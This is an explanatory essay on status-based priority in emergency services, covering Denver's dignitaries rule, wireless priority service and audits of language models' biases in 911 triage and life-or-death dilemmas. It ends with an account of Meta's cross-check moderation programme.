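American centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls. For police emergencies, Guey and colleagues describe AI classification as proposed and evaluated by researchers. Centres have a strong reason to go further, since one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022, according to a survey of 774 centres. In Europe, *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), describes AI use in call centres as growing exponentially.

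### A burglary report from the mayor's office

On 31 October 2013 the office of Denver's mayor, Michael Hancock, called 911 about a possible burglary. The dispatcher, Traci Rhodes, treated the report as "cold", meaning the crime was over, and held it for a car from the local precinct. A city spokeswoman later said in Westword's *Top six ways Colorado VIPs should be treated better* that an employee had seen someone run out of a closed office area, and that Rhodes should have treated it as a live situation. But Complete Colorado's *Audio gives new insight into Denver's 911-for-dignitaries debacle*, which published recordings of the calls, reported that the office didn't know when the crime had happened or whether anything was missing.

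The mayor's office waited more than 35 minutes, according to the Associated Press (2014), while Complete Colorado reported a delay of over an hour and a half. The mayor's staff then called a deputy police chief, Mary Beth Klee, who rang the dispatch centre. A supervisor there said dispatchers had "weapons calls" to deal with. Klee asked her to "be realistic" and added, "I'm not trying to bump people, but it's the Mayor, OK?" A patrol unit set off immediately after the complaint, according to *Denver ‘Dignitaries’ to receive priority police response for 911 calls* (2014).

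The city eventually concluded that there had been no crime, and the police wrote no report. That doesn't make the call frivolous, because most calls don't lead to a report. Police told Complete Colorado that they received over 300,000 calls a year but wrote only about 48,000 reports in 2013.

At the end of December the 911 system adopted a rule requiring dispatchers to notify a patrol supervisor whenever "Federal, State or Local Dignitaries (such as the Mayor or Governor)", or people in their offices, asked for police. On 9 April 2014 the city fired Rhodes under a separate policy, which required her to judge an incident's importance by "viewing it through the customer's perspective". This is a poor standard for a dispatcher, because nearly every caller thinks their call is urgent.

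Five days later a Denver woman, Kristine Kirk, called 911 to say that her husband was behaving erratically and that there was a gun in the house. She died of a gunshot about 13 minutes later, while still on the phone. So the public was already angry about 911 when The Denver Post revealed the dignitaries rule in late April. By 1 May the city was withdrawing it.

Daelene Mix, a spokeswoman for the safety department, said the rule was never intended to give elected officials priority. She had earlier said its purpose was "to ensure appropriate awareness", since dignitaries move all over the city and supervisors rarely know where they are. She also denied that the rule was a reaction to the mayor's complaint. The mayor's office said it had not asked for the rule or the dismissal.

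Mix may well be right about the intention, since the rule required only a notification. But the October call had already shown that a notification can affect dispatch, since the mayor's office got its car even though Klee also said she wasn't trying to bump people. The military doctors in Schwab and Singh's study worked harder for patients who outranked them, though no policy told them to. A patrol supervisor who learns that the mayor is waiting has at least as much reason to hurry, because the mayor runs the city that employs him. As with the flagged patients at NYU Langone, comparing response times would settle the question better than anyone's statement.

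Denver dropped the dignitaries rule but kept the idea of alerting a supervisor. Mix told Westword that a supervisor in the 911 centre would now also be notified, so that one person no longer had sole discretion over when to send help. As she described it, the alert didn't depend on who was calling. The Associated Press reported that the police also gave officers more authority to decide how to respond when somebody was in imminent danger.

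### Priority on the mobile network

When a disaster overloads a mobile network, many calls fail, including those of the people managing the response. The US government's Wireless Priority Service gives these people a better chance of getting through. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, set the service's current rules in a 2022 order, *Review of Rules and Requirements For Priority Services*. The rules sort users into five levels.

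| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executive leadership and policy makers | The president, governors, mayors, county commissioners and their staff, plus a few technicians essential to restoring networks |
| 2 | Disaster response and military command | Emergency managers, National Guard leaders, intelligence and diplomatic staff |
| 3 | Public health, safety and law enforcement command | Police, firefighters, ambulance services, search and rescue, hospital staff |
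| 4 | Public services, utilities and public welfare | Power, water, transport and financial services |
| 5 | Disaster recovery | People who run shelters, assess damage or manage medical recovery |

People in these jobs must still apply for the service. A federal or state agency checks each application, and the Department of Homeland Security approves or rejects it. Applicants can appeal to the department and then to the FCC. Users are supposed to give up the service when they no longer meet the criteria. In 2022 there were more than 606,000 authorised users, or roughly one for every 550 Americans.

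Users dial \*272 to request priority, according to *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, a page by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that runs the scheme. All users go ahead of ordinary callers, and phone companies consult the five priority levels only when congestion is extreme, so a firefighter usually has the same advantage as a governor. Priority makes no difference when the network has spare capacity. CISA reports that 95% of priority calls get through.

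Priority service reduces other callers' chances of connecting more when more priority users are in the same place. Suppose a phone mast can carry 100 calls and 400 people are trying to make one. If they all have the same chance, 25% get through. If four of them have priority and all four connect, the chance for the others falls only to about 24%. If 40 have priority and all connect, it falls to about 17%. Priority users are likely to gather wherever the disaster is, so the national average of one in 550 may not reflect their share at a particular mast.

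The FCC's rules allow phone companies to cut off or degrade other people's calls, without their consent, to make room for priority calls, unless those people are talking to 911. CISA says that priority calls don't cut off calls in progress. That may be true in current practice, since companies don't have to use this power, but ordinary callers have no right to that protection. Phone companies must keep a "reasonable amount" of capacity for the public, but the rules don't define that amount. Someone who hasn't yet reached 911 may have less protection than someone already talking to it, because priority users get radio channels "before any other users".

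### Why Denver's rule failed and the federal scheme lasted

Denver's rule covered mayors and their staff, as the federal scheme does, so the two differ mainly in what they offer. A mayor needs a working phone to order an evacuation, and other people benefit when her call gets through, so giving her call priority has instrumental value. But nobody outside the mayor's office gains much when police investigate a burglary there sooner. Denver's rule also applied at any time to any police request on a dignitary's behalf, even one unrelated to running the city, whereas the federal scheme matters only when the network is overloaded.

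The federal criteria are also public. The FCC wrote them partly because it was concerned that phone companies might otherwise break the law against discriminating between customers. It therefore had to set out who could have priority and on what grounds, and it invited comments before revising the rules. Denver's residents learned of their city's rule from a newspaper four months after it took effect.

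Even so, the order of the federal levels is hard to justify by the work people do. A county commissioner's assistant can qualify for Level 1, while an ambulance crew gets Level 3. In the first hour after an earthquake, the crew will often have the better use for a phone line. A defender could say that leaders need priority because they decide where crews go, which is a good argument for a governor but a weak one for her whole staff. The levels rarely apply, but they do so when phone lines are scarcest.

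The scheme's survival is also weak evidence that the public accepts it. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, still listed the rules in August 2026, but people whose calls fail in an earthquake will probably blame the earthquake, because they can't know that a priority user took the last channel. Most of the comments the FCC discusses on the wireless rules come from phone companies, their trade groups and government agencies. In Denver, the public could name the mayor who had benefited and the dispatcher who had lost her job, and Kirk had died two weeks before the story appeared. The federal scheme has better arguments behind it than Denver's rule, but it has had much less scrutiny from the people whose calls fail because of it.

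### Is status evidence of danger?

Denver could have made a better case for its rule by arguing that a caller's status helps the dispatcher judge the risk. Politicians attract threats, so an intruder in a mayor's office may be more dangerous than one in a shop. An attack there could also hurt staff and visitors and disrupt the city's government.

The argument is sound, but it wouldn't have put the mayor's call ahead of the weapons calls. To use invented numbers, suppose one in 1,000 reports of an office intruder ends in a serious injury, and the risk is ten times as high at a mayor's office, or one in 100. Suppose also that one in ten weapons calls ends in a serious injury. The mayor's call should then come first only if violence there would do more than ten times as much harm as violence at the weapons call. A smaller difference in expected harm could reasonably put his report ahead of an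 otherwise identical one from a shop.

The same reasoning applies to many people without titles. A woman whose former husband has threatened to kill her is also more likely to be a target than the average caller, and so is a shopkeeper robbers have attacked twice this year. To use this kind of evidence, a dispatcher needs a record of threats, because a list of dignitaries would include officials nobody has threatened and leave out most of the people in danger.

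Gloria Glidden, who had been a Denver dispatcher for 15 years, suggested a standard that is about right. She said police should certainly send a car if the mayor's office reported threats, bodily harm or a problem affecting the city's operation, but that officials shouldn't otherwise get more than "a normal taxpaying citizen".

An attack on an elected official can do harm that the shopkeeper's case doesn't involve, because it can frighten others out of public life and deprive voters of the person they chose. That is a good reason to give threatened officials bodyguards, which a city can pay for openly without taking a patrol car away from someone else's emergency.

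### Eleven models as police dispatchers

A language model that classifies calls might treat a caller's social position as a sign of danger without being instructed to. In a May 2026 audit, Guey and colleagues measured how models react to other personal details. They wrote 15 pairs of 911 transcripts, with only one detail differing within each pair, such as whether a suspect wore Islamic dress, whether the victim was a man or a woman, or whether the caller described the suspect as Black.

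The researchers gave both versions to 11 models in English and Mandarin Chinese, 30 times each, which produced 19,800 classifications. They instructed every model to judge only the incident. They then numbered the levels from 1 (OMEGA) to 5 (ECHO) and compared the averages for the two versions. The table shows the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction.

| Detail | English | Mandarin |
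|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or a Muslim name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Man or woman | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Suspect described as Black | 0.109 | 0.055 |

A difference of 0.2 is equivalent to one call in five moving by one level. The average difference was much larger for ambiguous calls than for clear ones. In six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, it was 0.015. In the other nine, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, it was 0.207. Every difference of half a level or more came from those nine.

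The direction of the effect also varied. Signs that a suspect was Muslim raised the priority of the abandoned bag call by 0.385 levels in English, but lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233. A few models accounted for most of that drop, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered the call by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home, models gave women higher priority than men in both languages. Describing the follower as Black lowered the priority in English. Across all the scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest average difference, at 0.269, and Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest, at 0.033.

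The smaller differences are less certain than the statistics suggest. Guey and colleagues used settings meant to remove random variation, and their 30 runs used ten different opening and closing phrases three times each. Repeating a phrase therefore adds little new information, but the significance tests count every run separately. The study also doesn't establish the correct level for each call, so it can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its two answers was wrong.

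None of the 15 pairs changed the caller's job, wealth or rank, so the audit doesn't show whether a model would favour a mayor. It does suggest testing ambiguous calls, where personal details had the most influence. The report from Hancock's office was ambiguous because the burglary could have been over or the intruder could still have been nearby. Human dispatchers also find such calls harder to classify. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Simpson and Orosco of 515,155 police calls, in which dispatchers classified 93% of in-progress calls correctly and 83% of the rest.

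A city could test a model with three versions of the Denver call. One would come from the mayor's office, one from an accountant's office, and one from the accountant's office with a recent death threat added. If the model raised the call's priority as much for the mayor's office as for the death threat, it would be giving far too much weight to the title.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or decide which calls get help first. The same category includes emergency patient triage systems, so it would also cover a European hospital's use of a language model to sort emergency patients.

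As EENA points out, the Act doesn't ban these systems, but it requires their providers to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, meet accuracy standards and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes a further duty on providers to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

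Favouritism towards politicians doesn't fit easily under discrimination law, which mostly concerns characteristics such as race, sex and religion. The reference to health and safety is more useful, because a model that moves officials up the queue can delay somebody else's ambulance. But the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act would therefore cover a model that had learned to favour mayors, but might not cover a simple flag that people had added to favour them. It wouldn't have covered Denver's rule, because that was an instruction to human dispatchers.

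These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public dispatch centre that installs an AI system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

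## Driverless cars and kidneys: whose life models choose to save

Unlike the police-dispatch audit, some experiments have tested the effect of social status directly, by asking people, and later language models, which of two strangers should live. The best-known was an online game about driverless cars, whose players tended to save executives ahead of homeless people. Researchers now use its results as a benchmark for the moral judgement of AI systems.

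### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million volunteers took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Each player judged 13 accidents in which a driverless car's brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the player clicked on the outcome they preferred.

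The accidents varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Several factors could change at once. To separate their effects, the researchers calculated the difference between how often players spared characters with one attribute and how often they spared characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over all combinations of the other factors. For age, the difference was 0.49. Since one group always survives, players spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

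Players clearly preferred to spare people of higher status, though less strongly than they preferred humans to pets, more lives to fewer, or the young to the old. Among individual characters, doctors ranked just behind children and pregnant women. Executives ranked lower, homeless people lower still, and criminals below dogs. Some players may have favored doctors over executives because they were thinking about usefulness. But nothing in the game suggested that the doctor would treat anyone hurt in the crash, so her job gave her social worth rather than instrumental value.

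Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, both richer and poorer players tended to prefer saving people of higher status. This preference varied much more between countries than with income. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, grouping those with similar preferences. The preference for higher status was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France.

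### Germany's rule, and a third option

A year before these results came out, a German government commission published official rules for such cases in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Its fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. The rules put people ahead of animals and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. In unavoidable accidents, they prohibit "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", in the wording given by iMOVE, an Australian transport research organisation.

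The rule's examples are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, not social status. Still, it would be odd to read a ban on "any distinction" as allowing a car to favor people of higher status. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, explained the ban in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* by saying that human dignity is inviolable.

Awad and colleagues pointed out that the rule clashes with the public's strong wish to save children, and warned of a backlash the first time a car kills a child in such a dilemma. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replied that the game gave players no way to ask for equal treatment. They gave about half of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a similar forced choice, and gave the rest a third option of treating both groups equally. Among people forced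 to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it.

People may have picked the third option only because it didn't mention killing, so in a second study Bigman and Gray described it as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This time 84.7% wanted cars to ignore status. The same respondents didn't always choose the most egalitarian answer, since 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. This suggests they weren't endorsing equality just because it sounds good, though Bigman and Gray accept that people who discriminate often do.

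### Do larger models choose as people do?

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) tested 75 model configurations on the dilemmas. They included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and several Chinese companies, some tested both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most configurations answered 10,000 scenarios built from the same nine factors, and those with extended reasoning answered 5,000.

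Takemoto estimated each model's nine preferences in the way Awad and colleagues had estimated people's, then measured how far apart the two sets were:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's preference on a factor and h is the human preference. A smaller D means the model's choices are closer to people's. D fell slowly as models got larger. It was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large had a D only about 21% lower.

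Reasoning also brought models closer, mainly the smaller ones. Based on the study's fitted coefficients, it reduced the distance by about 20% for a model with 10 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion, and made no difference at around 550 billion.

The paper gives no separate result for social status, because its analysis combines all nine factors into one distance, D. A larger model could therefore be closer to people overall without being closer on status. A model also scores worse if it ignores status. Suppose the human preference for higher-status people is 0.3. A model that gave status no weight but matched people on everything else would have a distance of 0.3. A model that favoured executives as much as people do, and differed from them only on age, by 0.2, would have a distance of 0.2 and count as better aligned.

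Takemoto acknowledges that the human answers come mostly from Western countries and aren't a universal moral standard, but suggests that larger or reasoning models would be more reliable where ethical failures have serious consequences. That may be right about saving more lives, which most people and many moral theories favor. It is probably wrong about status, since when people are given the option, most say cars should ignore status.

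### How a tie-break can import status

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues looked at the reasons models give for their choices. They wrote 640 dilemmas about a car with failed brakes. The characters included doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people. A second model then sorted the explanations into 16 types, such as saving the vulnerable or maximising future contributions to society.

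In one case, a model had to save either five men or five homeless people. It reasoned that the numbers were equal and that a random choice would be the least biased. It then added that, to avoid disruption or the appearance of bias, it might be "marginally preferable" to save the group with "potentially higher social standing". The question had not suggested standing as a reason, and the model used it only because it had to choose and had no other reasons left.

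The model's final answer, however, was to save the homeless people. Samway and colleagues had asked for only the letter A or B, so the model may have picked the wrong letter. The second model labelled the explanation as a random choice that also favoured the underprivileged, although the first model's argument was for saving the people with higher status. An auditor who counted only the decisions or the labels would have recorded this case as favouring the homeless people and missed the argument for status. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to read some of the explanations.

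Models gave other weak reasons for their choices in other ties. Given two criminals and two women, one model's answer described the choice as essentially random, then saved the criminals because they came first in the question. Another model saved five athletes over five men partly because athletes may have a higher public profile, which amounts to favouring fame. For two executives and two homeless people, a third model's output said a coin flip would be best, but the model had no way to make one. Any program that calls a language model can easily fix this by drawing a random number.

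A random draw helps only if the model identifies a tie. Faced with five doctors and five homeless people, one model described their lives as equally valuable, then saved the doctors because society would find them harder to replace. The Seattle committee used the same reasoning about social worth. Asking models to reason before deciding raised their average score for saving the larger group in dilemmas about social status from 0.63 to 0.77, where 1 means always saving it. They were therefore less likely to let several people die to save one doctor or executive.

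Usefulness is more relevant in a lifeboat, where a sailor's skills may save everyone aboard. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models which of nine people to leave behind when a boat could hold only eight. Four models left the artist and three left the grandmother, mostly because that person seemed least useful for survival. Claude Opus 4.1 left the able-bodied sailor to preserve diversity, even though a sailor could help the group reach land. Neuman and colleagues warn that such answers can reproduce assumptions about age, productivity and social worth. They suggest testing usefulness during the rescue separately from a person's long-term contribution, and offering random selection as an option.

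### Kidneys and coin tosses

A model may decline to toss a coin even when it can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) asked nine models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared their answers with those people gave in earlier experiments.

| What differed between the patients | How models compared with people |
|---|---|
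| Age, drinking and number of dependants | Both favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people favoured patients with more dependants, but models did so inconsistently, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred those with fewer. |
| Age, drinking and general health | People generally put age ahead of drinking. Many models did the reverse. |
| Contested combinations of factors such as crimes, child dependants, obesity and waiting time | Models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant. People gave more to waiting time and obesity. |

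Of these factors, working hours are the closest to social importance, although they leave out unpaid care. The models gave working hours more weight than people did.

Models were also much more uniform than people. In the first experiment, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's. Some models decided by a single factor. Two versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, regardless of her drinking or health. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often across the scenarios, but models hardly ever did.

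Training on 3,960 human decisions made four smaller models better at predicting what people would choose. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when it had to pick a patient, about the same as a simple decision tree built from the same data. The models also learned to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice.

Newer models behaved very differently in an August 2026 study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce described two patients with kidney failure who were alike except that one had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, which may have contributed to the failure. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning and some without. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit. Models did so in 24.7% of their answers without reasoning and 9.4% with it.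 Nearly all the configurations usually chose at random.

Models and people rated such patients about equally responsible for their behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But models rated it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people. When models chose randomly, they usually stated in their reasoning that the patient was responsible, then set this aside for the sake of fairness.

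Hosseini and colleagues worry that when a model's assessment of blame matches a doctor's, she will expect its recommendation to reflect that assessment. This could well mislead her, but there is no contradiction in assigning blame and not basing the recommendation on it. Emergency doctors can think a drunk driver caused his own injuries and still treat him in his turn.

The models tossed coins in 2026 but not in the earlier study. Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording of the coin-toss option made little difference, and suggest that the change came from the cases. Their two patients had the same medical prospects and differed only in something the models would not base a choice on. In the earlier study, patients often differed in age or health, which the models treated as good reasons to choose. Most of the models tested in 2026 were also newer, which may explain part of the change.

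Neither kidney study tested whether today's models would also toss a coin between a cleaner and a government minister, and Hosseini and colleagues say their results may not extend to social roles. A model might well treat a minister's job as a reason to choose her, as another model did with the doctors' skills.

### Should machines follow the majority?

Awad and colleagues make a practical case for considering public preferences. If people reject the rules built into driverless cars, they won't buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and everyone loses the benefits. They say policymakers needn't follow the majority, and they don't claim it is always right. Others might go further and argue that in a democracy neither engineers nor ethicists have the authority to decide who dies.

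Even on that view, someone has to decide which preference counts. Players of the Moral Machine favoured executives, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore status. The second result is the better guide to policy because those respondents were choosing a rule for cars and could choose equal treatment, while the players had to pick a victim. Bigman and Gray also ask what would happen if the game made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might show a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to program it into cars.

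Following local preferences would be awkward. France is in the cluster of countries with the strongest preference for saving high-status people, so a car entering from a neighbouring country might have to give more weight to executives' lives after crossing the border.

Turning a majority preference into a rule also makes it more extreme. Suppose 65% of people would save the executive and 35% the homeless man. A car that follows the majority saves the executive every time, so the homeless man's chance of survival falls from 35% to zero. The car could instead copy the split and save him 35% of the time. That would respect the range of opinion, but he could still reasonably ask why he doesn't get 50%. Most people's preference for the executive isn't an answer to that question, especially as few of them are likely to be homeless.

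### What forced choices can show

Real drivers almost never have to choose between two strangers whose jobs they know. A car's sensors can't distinguish an executive from an unemployed man in a suit, and Bigman and Gray note that ignoring personal features suits current technology better. Real kidney allocation also depends on blood and tissue matching, logistics and regulation, which Dickerson and colleagues deliberately left out. A model's answer to a trolley problem may therefore reveal little about how it would behave in hospital software.

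Awad and colleagues reply that people should agree on the rules beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a model's answers predict what it will do in actual use. The emergency-room tests in which a patient's income changed a model's recommendations are better evidence of that, because the model was making ordinary medical decisions, not judging whose life was worth more.

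Still, less dramatic ties are common in any queue. Suppose a hospital's phone line gets 200 pairs of equally urgent calls a day, and one caller in each pair has a more prestigious job. Tossing a coin would put that caller first about 100 times. A system that treated favouring higher standing as "marginally preferable", and did so only to break ties, would put that caller first all 200 times.

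## Meta's cross-check: extra review for prominent accounts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sometimes removes posts by mistake when enforcing its rules. Its cross-check programme, which dates from 2013, gives certain posts extra human review before deciding whether to remove them. Until 2021, Meta chose these posts entirely by who had posted them. Meta has too few careful reviewers for all the posts it flags, so cross-check determines which posts get a more accurate review. It doesn't move posts higher in people's feeds, which X has done for its owner's posts.

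The public learned about the programme in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Some Meta staff had called the practice "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Oversight Board, a body it had created to review its moderation decisions, for non-binding advice. The board asked 74 questions, received full answers to 58, and published its opinion in December 2022. At the time, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes.

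### Accounts on the list

The older route into cross-check is a set of lists. In October 2021 they covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. By 2022 there were six categories:

- politicians, ministries and other civic or government accounts
- accounts connected with a major world event, such as an athlete's during the Olympic Games
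- media organisations, businesses, communities and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake
- accounts where a mistake could cause Meta legal trouble
- accounts whose content Meta's staff were already discussing

Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to cross-check. Meta then limited this to a designated group, but the Board found that a single employee could still add an account without anyone else's approval. Most entries expired after a year, but entries for civic and government accounts had no default expiry. Meta later said it audited one small group, mainly former officials and other civic figures, only every three years.

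When software or a moderator flags an ordinary user's post, Meta usually removes it or covers it with a warning screen. A listed account's post stays up while it goes through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a moderator flags the post.
2. A regional team that knows the country and language checks it.
3. The Early Response Team, which knows the rules better but relies on translations, checks it again. This is the first team that can order its removal.
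4. That team may consult policy specialists, lawyers, and communications and public-policy staff.
5. Senior executives decide the rare cases that pose a large risk to the company.

The process favours the poster because it stops as soon as anyone after the first step finds that the post breaks no rule. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a flagged post goes through the second and third steps. A post that breaks no rule comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A post that does break a rule stays up if either reviewer is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. With a single reviewer, both figures would be 10%.

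Extra review doesn't have to favour one side. Another Meta system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends a case back to more reviewers for a majority decision. If three reviewers with the same 10% error rate voted, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, whether or not the post broke a rule.

The Early Response Team can also leave up a post that breaks a rule if the post is newsworthy or doesn't conflict with the rule's purpose. When the Board investigated, only about 0.01% of flagged content reached reviewers with this power through cross-check, but Meta couldn't remove a listed account's post without sending it to these reviewers first. Meta said that the same policies applied to everyone, but hardly anyone could get these exceptions, so they worked much like a privilege, and the list offered leniency as well as accuracy.

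### Days online

Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the violation might be, but a final decision took more than five days on average. It took about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post stayed in the queue for 222 days. Meta told the Board that most views happen soon after a post goes up, so a harmful post could do most of its damage before anyone removed it.

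The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The posts stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It told the Oversight Board that it would normally have disabled an account for this, but in Neymar's case it only removed the posts. Meta later signed a deal with him to stream games on Facebook.

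Meta judged the programme mainly by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that later reviewers found to break no rule. For listed accounts, this ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. Leaving posts up while they awaited review mostly protected acceptable posts when the rate was 90%, but at 30%, reviewers judged that seven in ten of those posts broke the rules. The rate doesn't measure whether the reviewers were right, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

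A large audience might seem a good reason to leave a prominent person's post up during the wait. Let q be the share of flagged posts that break no rule, and let R be the number of views a post gets while it waits. Let a be the good that each view of an acceptable post does, and b the harm from each view of a rule-breaking one. Leaving posts up then gains qRa on average and costs (1 − q)Rb, so it does more good than harm when

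q / (1 − q) > b / a

The audience, R, cancels out because it multiplies the harm as well as the good. If q is 0.9, leaving posts up is worthwhile even when a bad view does almost nine times as much harm as a good view does good. If q is 0.3, it is worthwhile only when the harm is less than about 0.43 times the good. A large audience is a strong reason to review a post quickly, but whether the post should stay up in the meantime depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong and how bad the suspected violation is. For intimate images posted without consent, b is so large that almost no overturn rate would justify leaving them up until the review.

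Meta, by contrast, told the Board that preventing wrongful removals mattered more than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship". That concern is about the company's reputation and has little to do with the person in the images.

### The ranked queue

In 2021 Meta added a second route, which it opened to all users in early 2022. After Meta flags a post, a program called the cross-check ranker scores it on five factors: how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be a mistake, how many people the post will probably reach, and how sensitive the account is. High-scoring posts wait for review by contractors or the regional team. Meta says this route accounted for a large majority of its several thousand daily cross-check reviews in 2021.

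Ranking posts is fairer in principle than listing people, since an unknown person whose video is spreading fast can score highly. But the Board found that the ranking gave the most weight to the sensitivity of the topic and of the account. Meta based the account's sensitivity largely on its existing lists. Prominent users therefore had an advantage in the ranked queue as well as guaranteed review through the list.

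The regional teams had to deal with listed accounts first and could review ranked posts only in the time left. If nobody reached a ranked post within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta applied the original penalty. So when reviewers were short of time, listed accounts' posts stayed up, while ordinary users' posts came down.

Many of those ordinary posts had broken no rule. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the flags they checked in this queue in February 2022, and about 70% between March and May. Suppose the queue holds 1,000 ordinary posts, 70% of them wrongly flagged, and half time out before review. Reviewers can save 350 acceptable posts among the 500 they reach. Meta removes the other 500 without further review, including another 350 acceptable posts.

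The share of posts that time out is an assumption, because the Board gave no figure for it. The overturn rates don't mean that most of Meta's removals were wrong, since the ranker selected posts partly because the flag was likely to be a mistake. But that makes the removals harder to defend, because Meta's own software had identified these posts as doubtful and the company removed them because it hadn't hired enough people to check.

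### Exemptions without review

Some flagged posts never reach either queue. Meta's software first looks for a "technical correction", which automatically stops one rule from being enforced against one account. This is an allowlist in the strict sense, because no one reviews the post. Meta told the Board that it applied about 1,000 of these corrections a day, mostly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation.

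Meta's example is a reputable publisher that posts so often that the spam filter keeps flagging it by mistake. Exempting such a publisher is easy to defend, because the spam rule is meant to stop junk, not frequent posts from legitimate sources.

However, exemptions can add up. In the past, different teams had given the same account different technical corrections, and Meta admitted that this had unintentionally exempted some accounts from many kinds of enforcement. The Board recommended banning technical corrections for severe violations and regularly auditing the actions they blocked. Auditing 1,000 blocked actions a day seems manageable for a company of Meta's size.

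### Whom the lists served

Meta's main defence is that mistakes about prominent accounts affect more people. Voters, for example, have an interest in seeing what their leaders write. This argument is impartial because it is based on how many readers are affected. But it supports reviewing any post that many people are likely to see. The ranker can predict this for every post, so the argument doesn't require a list of people.

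Meta also says that journalists and dissidents need protection. Governments and other opponents can organise supporters to mass-report a critic's posts, and software may mistake a reporter's account of a terrorist group for support of it. These are better reasons for a list, because journalists and dissidents face an unusual risk of wrongful removal whatever the size of their audience.

The Board agreed with much of this, but concluded that Meta had designed the system more directly to serve its business interests. Meta had a team that made sure all eligible government officials were on the list, and businesses could qualify by spending or earning a certain amount on its platforms. It had no comparable system for finding journalists and human-rights defenders, and relied instead on scattered decisions by staff who knew the country concerned. In deciding which accounts to include, Meta also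 considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. It could give its highest sensitivity rating to an account whose owner might complain to the chief executive.

The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the entities on the cross-check list and 42% of the content reviewed through it. Meta also made more money per user there than in any other market. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a programme meant mainly for dissidents and reporters in conflict zones, though some of it may reflect where large publishers and public figures are based.

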